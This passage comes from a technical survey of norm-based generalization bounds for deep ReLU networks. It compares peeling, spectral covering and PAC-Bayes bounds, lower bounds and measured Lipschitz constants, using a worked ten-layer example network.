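$$\frac{\mathbb{E}Z_{d+k}}{P_{d+k}} \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}Z_d}{P_d} + \frac{k\ln 2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda B^2\rho_d^2}{2m}.$$

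With the best λ, the last two terms add up to $B\rho_d\sqrt{2k\ln 2}/\sqrt m$. The 2018 proof treats the whole network as one block starting from the inputs, so the ratio is $\rho_0 = 1$. A block that starts higher up adds a term that is smaller by the factor $\rho_d$, and each block can have its own λ.

Sellke's general theorem adds up these contributions for any division of the network into blocks with boundaries $0 = d_0 < d_1 < \dots < d_k = L$:

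$$\hat R_S \;\le\; \frac{5B\,P_L}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^k \rho_{d_{i-1}}\sqrt{d_i - d_{i-1}}.$$

To get a formula without blocks, he starts a new one each time the ratio $\rho_d$ has fallen below the next power of one half. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns the sum into his main bound,

$$\hat R_S \;\le\; \frac{15B\,P_L}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\sum_{d=0}^{L-1}\rho_d}.$$

If every layer has rank 1, all the ratios are 1, their sum is L, and the bound again grows with the square root of depth. If each layer's Frobenius limit exceeds its spectral limit by at least a fixed factor, the ratios shrink geometrically and their sum stays below a constant at any depth. Sellke expects this to be the usual case. For the example network, $\rho_d$ is $10^{-d}$ with r = 100 and $10^{-d/2}$ with r = 10, and the sums are 1.11 and 1.46.

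He describes the bound as never worse than the 2018 one, which is true only up to a constant factor. At r = 100, the factor in front of the norm product is 15.8, compared with 4.72 for the 2018 bound (Theorem 1) at ten layers. The older bound stays smaller up to a depth of almost 160, mainly because of the constant 15 in the newer one. Using the general theorem with a separate block for every layer gives a factor of 5.56, which is smaller than Theorem 1's from 15 layers on.

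The 5 is larger than it has to be, because Sellke uses 5 in the deviation term where the bounded-differences inequality gives 1/2. Using 1/2, as in the derivation above, gives a factor of $1 + \sqrt{2\ln 2}\,\sum_i \rho_{d_{i-1}}\sqrt{d_i - d_{i-1}}$. With a single block, this is no larger than the factor in Theorem 1, so the claim that the bound is never worse holds exactly in this form. With one-layer blocks, the factor is 2.31 at r = 100 and 2.72 at r = 10.

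| Bound on the example network | r = 100 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 72,000 |
| Golowich and colleagues, Theorem 1 | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 670 |
| Sellke, main bound | 7.1 × 10⁷ | 2,600 |
| Sellke, one-layer blocks | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 1,030 |
| One-layer blocks with the smaller constants | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 380 |
| Product of Frobenius norms over √m, with no other factor | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 141 |

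The last row shows what these bounds would give if the peeling steps added no depth factor. Eight years of work reduced that factor from 512 to between 2 and 5, and most of the remaining excess comes from the product of the norms.

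## What peeling loses by treating each layer separately

A complexity bound can be too large because the proof is wasteful, so that the bound exceeds the true complexity of the class. It can also be too large because the class contains functions far more extreme than any that training produces, even if the bound is about right for the class. A better proof fixes only the first problem, and the second needs a smaller class. The 2015 peeling bound had both problems. Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues mostly avoids the first, at least for classes that limit only the Frobenius norms of the layers, so nearly all of its remaining excess comes from the second.

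### Networks that come close to the bound

Let M again be the product of the Frobenius limits $M_1, \dots, M_L$. Each limit applies to its own layer regardless of the others, so the class includes networks in which every matrix has rank 1 and all of them amplify the same direction. The single-unit chains from the discussion of depth independence are examples. When every layer is at its limit and the last layer may flip the sign, these chains compute $\pm M[w\cdot x]_+$ for any unit vector w.

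These networks alone give the class a large complexity. Write $S(w) = \sum_i \sigma_i [w\cdot x_i]_+$. Since $[z]_+ - [-z]_+ = z$ for every number z,

$$S(w) - S(-w) = w\cdot\sum_i \sigma_i x_i.$$

When w points along the noise sum, the right-hand side is the length of that sum, so either S(w) or S(−w) is at least half that length in absolute value. Khintchine's inequality bounds the average length from below. If all the inputs have norm B, the result is

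$$\hat R_S \;\ge\; \frac{BM}{2\sqrt2\,\sqrt m} \;\approx\; 0.35\,\frac{BM}{\sqrt m}.$$

For ten layers, Theorem 1 has a factor of 4.72 where the lower bound has 0.35, so it overstates the complexity of its class by at most a factor of 13. The 2015 bound overstates it by a factor of 110 to 1,450.

For the example network with r = 100, the product of the Frobenius limits is $10^9$, and the class has a complexity of at least 1.6 million. The example network never outputs a number above 1, but its class also includes networks with the same Frobenius norms that multiply some inputs by a billion.

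If the class also limits every spectral norm to 1, its complexity is at most 1, so 2.1 × 10⁷ is a bad bound for the class itself. Sellke's block argument uses the spectral limits only to shrink the depth factor, and the product of the Frobenius norms remains in the bound. With either class, the excess arises because this product is the right size only for layers that are close to rank 1 and aligned with each other.

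### Layers that cancel and layers that line up

A pair of small matrices shows how much alignment matters. Let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $W_1$ keeps only the first coordinate of its input and $W_2$ keeps only the second, then both matrices have Frobenius norm 1 and spectral norm 1, but $W_2 W_1 = 0$. If the second layer is also $W_1$, the composition is $W_1 W_1 = W_1$, which has norm 1. The product of the layers' norms is 1 in both cases.

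A rank-1 matrix has a single input direction and a single output direction. The product of two such matrices has a norm equal to the product of their norms times |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the first matrix's output direction and the second's input direction. For random directions in 100 dimensions, |cos θ| averages about 0.08. A product of ten rank-1 matrices of norm 1 includes nine of these cosine factors, so its norm averages about $10^{-10}$ when the directions are random, compared with 1 when they are perfectly aligned.

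A bound for a network with activations cannot replace the product of the layers' norms with the norm of the product of their matrices. Suppose the first layer sends a number $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$ and the second sends $(a, b)$ to $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. The product of the matrices is zero, but with a ReLU between them the network computes $|x|/2$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, give such networks as a reason why their lower bound has to involve the product of the layers' norms.

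We can measure exactly how much peeling loses when the network has no activations. Without its ReLUs, the example network with r = 100 is a single linear predictor $x \mapsto w\cdot x$. Its square matrices preserve lengths and its last row has norm 1, so $w$ has length exactly 1. The class of all linear predictors with weight norm at most 1 has complexity of about 0.0045. Theorem 1 gives a bound of 2.1 × 10⁷, which is 4.7 billion times as large. The depth factor contributes a factor of 4.7, and the Frobenius norms contribute a factor of a billion.

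Combining the last two layers gives the first factor of 10. The row $W_{10}$ has norm 1 and the matrix $W_9$ has Frobenius norm 10, so the product of the norms is 10, but the row $W_{10}W_9$ has norm 1. The Frobenius norm of $W_9$ includes all 100 directions that the matrix can transmit, while the product $W_{10}W_9$ uses only one of them. Each of the other eight matrices contributes another factor of 10 in the same way.

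Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, give a general version of this calculation. For a deep linear network with k outputs, they bound the Gaussian complexity by

$$B\sqrt{\frac{k\,\min_j \operatorname{rank}(W_j)}{m}}\;\prod_{j=1}^L \|W_j\|,$$

where the norms are spectral. The proof multiplies all the matrices together before it uses any Frobenius norm. The rank of a product is at most the smallest rank among its factors, so the conversion from spectral to Frobenius norm costs at most the square root of that smallest rank, and it costs this once for the whole network. Peeling pays $\sqrt r$ at every layer. In the example network, the last layer is a row of rank 1 and there is one output, so the formula gives 0.0045 again.

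With r = 10, each matrix transmits only 10 of 100 directions. If the subspaces of successive layers are randomly oriented relative to each other, a vector keeps about $\sqrt{10/100} \approx 0.32$ of its length at each of the nine matrices, so the linear network's weight vector has length about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Yet the product of the Frobenius norms is 31,600. Each extra layer of this kind would multiply the bound by about 3 while shrinking the typical weight vector's length by the same factor.

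These calculations depend on linearity. For linear layers, $\|\sum_i \sigma_i W g(x_i)\|$ is at most the spectral norm of W times $\|\sum_i \sigma_i g(x_i)\|$, so peeling with spectral norms would lose nothing in the example. A ReLU acts on each $W g(x_i)$ before the sum, so W can no longer be factored out. The peeling lemma instead treats the rows of W one at a time and adds up their squared lengths, which brings in the Frobenius norm. A ReLU network can also compute many functions that no linear predictor can, so the complexity of its class may be larger than 0.0045. The linear case shows only that the norms themselves do not require a factor of a billion.

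### Why rank makes no difference

Pinto and colleagues trace part of the problem to the quantity that peeling passes from layer to layer. For a class of vector-valued functions, this quantity is the average largest length of the noise sum,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f}\Big\|\frac1m\sum_i g_i f(x_i)\Big\|,$$

with either Gaussian noise, as here, or random signs. They compare two classes of linear maps $x \mapsto Wx$. In the first, W is any matrix with spectral norm at most s. In the second, W must also have rank 1. Fix the noise and let $v = \frac1m\sum_i g_i x_i$. Linearity turns the noise sum into Wv, and no matrix in either class can make this longer than $s\|v\|$. The matrix

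$$W = \frac{s}{\|v\|^2}\, v v^{\top}$$

has rank 1 and spectral norm s, and it sends v to sv. Both classes therefore reach the same maximum for every draw of the noise, and their norm-based complexities are equal. Yet the full-rank class is obviously richer. It includes the identity map, for instance, which passes on all of the input, while a rank-1 matrix passes on a single number.

The noise enters as a single vector, and one direction is enough to fit it, so the extra directions of a full-rank matrix do not improve the fit. The paper fixes this by giving each output coordinate its own noise variables. The chain-rule bounds in a later section start from this change.

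At a fixed Frobenius norm, the Frobenius version also ignores rank. In the peeling lemma, the supremum over W is attained by a matrix with a single non-zero row, which has rank 1, so limiting every hidden layer to rank 1 would leave the lemma's right-hand side unchanged. The bound for the example network falls from 2.1 × 10⁷ at r = 100 to 670 at r = 10 only because the Frobenius norm shrinks when some of the singular values go from 1 to 0. A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 and a matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 10 both have Frobenius norm 10, although the first never stretches a vector and the second can stretch one tenfold.

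In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) express this looseness as sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to bring the generalisation gap below a given level. If all L matrices have spectral norm 1 and r equal non-zero singular values, the product of their Frobenius norms is $r^{L/2}$, so the required sample grows like $r^L$. In the example network only nine of the ten matrices have rank r, so the exponent is 9. Even without the depth factor, bringing the bound down to 1 would take a billion examples for r = 10 and $10^{18}$ for r = 100.

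### Lower bounds and their assumptions

Two papers from 2017 prove, under different assumptions, that complexity can grow with the product of the layer norms. Both conclude that this dependence cannot be avoided in general.

The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues is about spectral norms. It covers ordinary ReLU networks with a single output and at least two units in every other layer, and it holds for any set of inputs. If the product of the spectral norms may be as large as Λ, then

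$$\hat R_S \;\ge\; c\,\Lambda\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}}{m}$$

for some constant c. (The printed statement leaves out the factor 1/m that belongs to the paper's own definition of complexity.) The proof builds a ReLU network that computes a linear function. To preserve the sign of $w\cdot x$, the network keeps $[w\cdot x]_+$ in one unit and $[-w\cdot x]_+$ in another, carries both through the middle layers unchanged, and subtracts them at the end. The first layer then has spectral norm $\sqrt2\,\|w\|$ and the last has $\sqrt2$, while the middle layers have 1. The class therefore includes every linear predictor with weight norm up to Λ/2. By Khintchine's inequality, c can be $1/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 0.35.

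For the example network, Λ = 1 and the lower bound is 0.0016, which is compatible with a useful guarantee. The paper calls it unfortunate that its lower bound involves only the product of spectral norms, because its upper bound contains a further factor that the lower bound does not match.

Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound for any Schatten p-norm. If layer j has Schatten p-norm at most $M_j$, then for some choice of inputs and some loss with Lipschitz constant 1/γ, the complexity is at least of order

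$$\frac{B\prod_j M_j}{\gamma\sqrt m}\cdot h^{\max\{0,\;1/2-1/p\}}.$$

For the Frobenius norm, p = 2 and the width factor is 1, so the lower bound agrees with Theorem 1 except for the square root of depth. For the spectral norm, the width factor is $\sqrt h$, so the paper concludes that limits on the spectral norms alone can't give a bound independent of the width.

This second conclusion needs more care, because for networks deeper than one layer the construction requires an activation that does not act on each unit separately. The network multiplies each coordinate of the input by its own weight and then takes the maximum over the coordinates. Each input has a single non-zero coordinate, so the maximum returns that coordinate's weighted value, or zero if it is negative. Each of the 100 weights can then fit its own share of the noise independently. With h = 100, m = 50,000 and all norms equal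 to 1, the complexity is about 0.018, four times that of the linear predictor. An ordinary layer could also combine the coordinates by adding them, but its row of ones would have norm $\sqrt{100} = 10$. On these inputs the maximum can replace the sum, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The theorem thus leaves open whether ReLU networks with spectral limits incur the width factor. It also relies on inputs chosen to suit the argument, whereas Bartlett and colleagues allow any inputs.

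Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, argue that lower bounds of this type reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. They criticize the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and similar results, including one that relies on a network of width 1 with a one-dimensional input. They add that these results do not cover networks whose spectral norms are of order 1, or bounded losses.

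The functions $x \mapsto cx$ with $|c| \le M$ illustrate the point about scale. On a sample where every input is 1, their complexity is about $0.8M/\sqrt m$, which is 3.6 million for $M = 10^9$ and $m = 50{,}000$. As classifiers, though, they hardly differ, since only the sign of $c$ matters. For any given $c$, all examples with the same label have the same margin loss, which is between 0 and 1. The class can therefore fit noise only by adjusting two numbers in that range, so the complexity of the losses is at most about 0.0025, however large $M$ is. The contraction inequality doesn't capture this because it uses the slope of the loss but not its upper bound.

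The complexity of the aligned rank-1 networks from the start of this section shrinks in the same way. Under the margin loss, each example's loss depends on the weights only through the score $w\cdot x$, and it never rises as that score grows. The class therefore behaves like linear classifiers in 100 dimensions, with complexity of order $\sqrt{100/m}$, or 0.045 before constants, even when M is a billion. So the networks that make Theorem 1 nearly tight have low complexity once the loss is bounded. Golowich and colleagues' construction instead uses the unbounded loss z/γ.

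The case of spectral norms of order 1 also matters in practice, since, as Ledent and colleagues note, one can force the norms to be 1 in training. For such networks the lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues falls to roughly the level of a linear predictor, far too low to rule out a good guarantee. But neither this low bound nor the bounded loss provides such a guarantee. The class of deep networks contains much more than aligned rank-1 chains, and its complexity under a bounded loss might still be close to 1. The lower bounds show only that an argument using just the norm of each layer and the slope of the loss cannot remove the product of the norms.

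### How far trained networks are from the worst case

This would matter less if training produced aligned layers. One way to check whether it does is to compare the product of the layers' spectral norms with the network's actual Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, shows that the product is an upper bound on that constant for feedforward networks with 1-Lipschitz activations. But *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out that the product of two functions' smallest Lipschitz constants can be larger than the smallest constant of their composition.

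Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain where the gap comes from. Near a given input x, a ReLU network is linear, and its matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) is

$$W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1,$$

where $D_j(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of layer j and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all inputs. To reach the product of the layers' norms, each $D_j$ would have to turn the direction in which one layer writes most strongly into the direction in which the next reads most strongly. A diagonal matrix of zeros and ones can't rotate a vector. It can only delete some of its coordinates.

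They also work out how much this can help when the two directions, u and v, are random. The best choice keeps only the coordinates in which $u_i v_i$ is positive, or only those in which it is negative. In high dimensions, the inner product of what remains tends to 1/π, or about 0.32, in absolute value. So if each layer has one dominant singular value and the directions are random, every activation layer reduces the product by a factor of about π. The nine activation layers of a ten-layer network together reduce it by a factor of about 30,000.

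Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so Scaman and Virmaux propose an improved upper bound called SeqLip. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it finds the activation pattern that best aligns them, then multiplies the results. They tested it on networks with 20 units per layer, trained on 15,000 synthetic points. The inputs were two-dimensional, so a grid search could find the true constant almost exactly.

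| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From four layers to ten, the true Lipschitz constant grows less than threefold, while the product of spectral norms grows almost 600-fold. At ten layers, the spectral product is 1,100 times too large and the Frobenius product is 430,000 times too large. SeqLip reduces the spectral product by only a factor of 8, well short of the ideal 30,000, partly because the layers have more than one large singular value. Its estimate is still 144 times too large. A pairwise method leaves out how three or more layers fit together and which activation patterns can occur at the same time, and the remaining error must come from these omissions.

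Larger networks are harder to judge because no grid search is possible. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the product was 4.5 million, and the largest stretching factor that Scaman and Virmaux could find was 108. They suspected that their search had missed larger ones. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the product was 36 million and their approximation to SeqLip was 5.5 million. They left open whether either figure was close to the network's true maximum stretching factor.

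Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, approach the true value from below. They compute the spectral norm of the Jacobian at many training examples and take the largest, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection, the lower bound and the product of the layers' constants were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. That is an average factor of about 6 per layer. The product was already of order $10^{27}$ before training began. (It includes normalisation layers and skip connections, so it is not purely a product of weight norms.)

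The gap also widens during training. Over the last third of ResNet50's training, the fitted growth rates imply that the product rose about twentyfold, while the largest measured stretching factor rose about 20 per cent.

Khromov and Singh checked whether a lower bound from training examples missed extreme behaviour elsewhere. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs and 45 training points, the lower bound was 135.8 and the product 389.1. Sampling a million points across the whole input region gave only 144.2, and extending the region did not change the result. The function changed most steeply near the decision boundary, which runs close to the training points. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and evaluated a million mixtures of them. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2.

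None of this rules out extreme behaviour at some point far from the data in a large network. That hardly matters for generalisation, because the empirical Rademacher complexity depends only on a function's values on the sample. Measurements near the data show that trained networks are far from the aligned worst case that the norm products describe. For some architectures, the layer-by-layer product does not exist. A standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unrestricted, so Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for vision transformers.

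However, replacing the product with a measured Lipschitz constant would not by itself give a good bound. Golowich and colleagues consider the class of all functions on n-dimensional inputs with a given Lipschitz constant Λ, whether or not a network computes them. The complexity of this class is at most of order $B\Lambda/m^{1/n}$, which does not depend on depth or any other norm. But with Λ = B = 1, n = 100 and m = 50,000, the bound is 0.90 before constants, and halving it would require $2^{100}$ times as much data.

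## Covering numbers and spectral norms

Limiting only the Lipschitz constant allows far too many functions, so a useful bound must also limit the weights in some other way. Bartlett and colleagues proved such a bound, in which the spectral norms of the layers still multiply but everything else about the layers enters through a sum. For the example network with r = 100, this gives a factor of about 2,700, compared with a billion from peeling.

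The proof bounds the covering number of the outputs that networks in the class can produce on the sample, and brings in the random signs only at the end.

### Covering one layer

Let W be a single matrix, and suppose the inputs have root-mean-square length at most b over the sample. Suppose also that the Euclidean lengths of the rows of W add up to at most a, where this sum is the (2,1) norm by rows from the first section. The first step is to find a finite list of matrices such that, for every such W, some matrix in the list gives nearly the same outputs on the sample.

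The argument, which goes back to the mathematician Bernard Maurey, approximates W by a sparse random mixture. Write W as a weighted sum of very simple matrices with a single non-zero entry each. Such a matrix reads one input coordinate and passes it, possibly with its sign reversed, to one unit. Scale each of them so that its output on the sample has root-mean-square size 1. If $c_j$ is the root-mean-square size of input coordinate j, the entry $W_{uj}$ then needs weight $|W_{uj}|\,c_j$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each row $w_u$ bounds the total weight:

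$$\sum_u\sum_j |W_{uj}|\,c_j \;\le\; \sum_u \|w_u\|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j c_j^2} \;\le\; ab.$$

Now draw k of the simple matrices at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and multiply their average by the total weight. The result equals W on average, and its outputs have a mean squared error of at most $(ab)^2/k$. Some sequence of k draws must do at least as well as the average, so $k = (ab/\varepsilon)^2$ draws are enough for an error of ε. There are $2h^2$ simple matrices to draw from, and therefore

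$$\ln N(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{a^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil \ln(2h^2).$$

The width appears explicitly only in the logarithm, but it can also affect the bound through a. For a given Frobenius norm, a is largest when all h rows have the same length, when it equals $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm. In the example network with r = 100, every row has length 1 and a = 100. The lemma then gives ln N ≈ 10⁷ at ε = 0.1, whereas covering the 10,000-dimensional space of matrices directly gives ln N of only about 30,000. Sparsification therefore gives a better bound only for matrices with some structure, such as low rank or a few dominant rows.

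### Passing the error through the later layers

The proof covers the possible outputs of the first layer, then covers the possible outputs of the second layer for each element of that first cover, and so on through the remaining layers. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their logarithms add.

Let $G_i$ be the true outputs of layer i on the sample, $\hat G_i$ their approximations, and $s_i$ the limit on the layer's spectral norm. Suppose the cover of layer i has radius $\varepsilon_i$. Since the ReLU never increases distances,

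$$\|G_i - \hat G_i\| \;\le\; \|W_iG_{i-1} - \hat W_i\hat G_{i-1}\| \;\le\; s_i\,\|G_{i-1}-\hat G_{i-1}\| + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the norms are root-mean-square lengths over the sample. Peeling can't use the spectral norm in this way, because it has to move W outside a noise sum. Here W acts on the difference between two outputs for the same example, which it can stretch by at most $s_i$.

Repeating the step bounds the output error by $\sum_i \varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}s_j$. The inputs to layer $i$ have size at most $B\prod_{j<i}s_j$. This second bound must also hold for the approximate networks, but their sparse mixtures may exceed the spectral limits. Nong and Ledent, who use a similar layer-by-layer proof, fix this by halving the radius of the cover and replacing each centre with a nearby matrix that satisfies the limits.

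It remains to divide the total error ε among the layers. If layer i may cause a share $\alpha_i$ of it, the one-layer lemma gives a cost of

$$\frac{B^2\prod_j s_j^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{(a_i/s_i)^2}{\alpha_i^2}\,\ln(2h^2).$$

The layers below i enlarge its inputs and the layers above enlarge its error, so the product of the spectral norms appears in the cost of every layer. The row norm $a_i$ appears only in the cost of its own layer. When the proof adds up the costs, the product comes out as a common factor and the ratios $a_i/s_i$ remain inside a sum. The total is smallest when $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $(a_i/s_i)^{2/3}$, which gives

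$$\ln N(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{B^2\prod_j s_j^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L (a_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^3\ln(2h^2).$$

If all the ratios are equal, the cube contributes $L^3$. One factor of $L$ comes from adding the log covering numbers of the $L$ layers. The other two arise because each layer may cause only $1/L$ of the error, and its log covering number grows with the inverse square of that share.

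The last step converts the cover into a bound on Rademacher complexity. A cover at a single radius ε gives a bound that shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$, even with the best choice of ε. Dudley's integral combines covers at many radii and gives a bound that shrinks like $(\ln m)/\sqrt m$, because $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ is proportional to 1/ε and its integral grows only logarithmically as the smallest radius shrinks.

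### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

$$\text{error rate} \le \text{margin error} + \tilde O\left(\frac{B\ln h}{\gamma\sqrt m}\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The margin error is the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms. The norms are those of the trained network. The proof avoids fixing limits on these norms in advance by applying the bound to a grid of possible limits and dividing δ among them.

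Bartlett and colleagues use the term *spectral complexity* for the product times the sum. Each ratio in the sum is 1 for a matrix with a single non-zero row, and can reach $\sqrt{hr}$ for a matrix of rank r with evenly spread rows. The number of classes does not appear in the bound, because the proof constructs covers for whole output vectors. Earlier analyses handled each class's score separately, so their bounds grew with the square root of the number of classes.

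For the example network with r = 100, each square matrix has a ratio of 100 and the last row has a ratio of 1. The sum to the power 3/2 is 2,721, and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives about 12. Each square matrix's ratio is ten times the Frobenius norm that peeling uses, but this bound doesn't multiply the ratios together. With r = 10 and rows of equal length, each square matrix has a ratio of 31.6 and the bound is about 3.9. If each square matrix instead has ten rows of length 1 and ninety zero rows, the bound falls to 1.25.

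A network of the same kind with 100 layers and r = 100 would have a bound of about 440, so depth alone has a limited effect. Larger spectral norms increase the bound more. If every layer of the ten-layer network had spectral norm 2 with the same ratios, the bound would grow by a factor of $2^{10}$, to about 12,000. Lower bounds show that some dependence on the product of spectral norms is unavoidable for the unbounded class.

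### Margins divided by the spectral complexity

Multiplying a network's last layer by 10 multiplies all its margins by 10 without changing its predictions. Such rescaling could make a bound that used margins but no norms arbitrarily small. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the margins therefore need normalising. In the theorem, the spectral complexity grows by the same factor as the margins, so the two factors cancel.

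Bartlett and colleagues tested whether the normalised margins reflect how hard a task is. They trained a version of AlexNet by plain stochastic gradient descent, without regularisation, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and separately on the same photographs with random labels. A network can memorise random labels but learns nothing from them about how to classify new images. The raw margins had similar distributions in the two cases, but after division by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller.

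Under the same normalisation, the margins for MNIST digits were far larger than those for CIFAR-10, consistent with MNIST being the easier task. When both datasets had random labels, MNIST was slightly harder than CIFAR-10. The margins for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, resembled those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error on CIFAR-100 was also large. The normalised margins stabilised during training, even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins.

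These plots are better evidence for the product of spectral norms than for the rest of the formula. They use the sum of absolute entries instead of the (2,1) norm, though switching to the (2,1) or Frobenius norm made a negligible difference. They also omit the logarithms, and they compare tasks without showing that the guaranteed error rate is below 1 for any of them.

### Perturbing the weights

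*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives nearly the same formula without covering numbers. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a network whose weights are random. One fixes a "prior" distribution over weights before seeing the data and picks a second distribution afterwards. The bound grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first.

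To say something about one particular network, the proof adds random noise to its weights. If, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output by more than γ/4 on any allowed input, then the original network satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \text{margin error} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

So the question is how much noise a network can tolerate. Let $U_i$ be the change in layer i, with spectral norm at most 1/L of that of $W_i$. An induction through the layers, much like the one for covers, shows that the output moves by at most

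$$eB\prod_{i}\|W_i\|\sum_{i}\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}.$$

The constant e appears because the noise also enlarges the other layers, each by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L.

Because the layers of a ReLU network can be rebalanced, one can assume that they all have the same spectral norm β. Let the noise in every weight be normal with standard deviation τ. With probability at least one half, each $U_i$ then has spectral norm at most $\tau\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$. The output condition therefore allows τ to be of order $\gamma/(LB\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)})$. With a normal prior centred at zero and the same τ, the KL divergence is the sum of all squared weights divided by $2\tau^2$. Substituting τ gives a bound of order

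$$\frac{B\,L\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}}{\gamma\sqrt m}\prod_i\|W_i\|\,\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}}.$$

The factor L reflects that all L layers change at once, and $\sqrt h$ comes from the spectral norm of the noise.

This bound improved on the covering bound in the first preprint of Bartlett and colleagues when the weights are dense. That preprint used the sum of the absolute values of all entries, which is then much larger than $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm. Their revision replaced the sum with the (2,1) norm. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised bound is always at least as good as theirs, ignoring logarithms, because the row lengths of a matrix add up to at most $\sqrt h$ times its Frobenius norm. The two bounds agree when all units have rows of equal length and all layers have equal ratios.

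The comparison changes when the published constants are included. The explicit covering bound has a factor of $72\ln(2h)\ln m$, which is about 4,100 here. In the PAC-Bayes proof, the example network with r = 100 and γ = 1 can have noise of only 0.00008 per weight, while a typical weight is 0.1.

| Bound on the excess error at γ = 1 | r = 100, no constants or logs | r = 10, no constants or logs | r = 100, with constants | r = 10, with constants |
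|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, Theorem 1 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 450 | 4.2 × 10⁷ | 1,300 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 12 | 3.9 | 50,000 | 16,000 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | 13 | 4.3 | 4,600 | 1,500 |

The r = 10 columns assume evenly spread rows. At r = 100, both new bounds are far below the peeling bound, with or without constants, but at r = 10 the peeling bound is the smallest once constants are included. All the values with constants are vacuous by a wide margin.

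Counting parameters gives a bound that is about as good. Neyshabur and colleagues cite a VC dimension of order $L^2h^2$, which gives 4.5 for the example network before constants. For layers with equal singular values, their own bound is smaller only if the rank is below $h/L$, which is 10 here. They conclude that norm-based bounds can't be expected to beat parameter counting for unstructured random matrices.

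*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of the PAC-Bayes proof. The proof adds equal noise in all directions, although trained networks tolerate much more change in some directions than in others, and its estimate of the noise's spectral norm is loose (about 41τ at h = 100 and L = 10, while the typical value is near 20τ). Yi, Jin and colleagues let the amount of noise vary with direction and choose it to minimise the KL divergence, using a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. Several earlier PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of their result.

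### Distance from initialisation

The full theorem of Bartlett and colleagues generalizes the version above by replacing $\|W_i\|_{2,1}$ with $\|W_i - M_i\|_{2,1}$, where $M_i$ is any reference matrix fixed before seeing the data. Sensible choices include the identity matrix for a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input, and the random matrix from which training started. The proof hardly changes. The outputs of the layers below are already fixed when layer $i$ is covered, so subtracting $M_i$ shifts every possible output by the same known amount, which does not change the number of balls needed to cover the set. The spectral norms in the product are still those of $W_i$.

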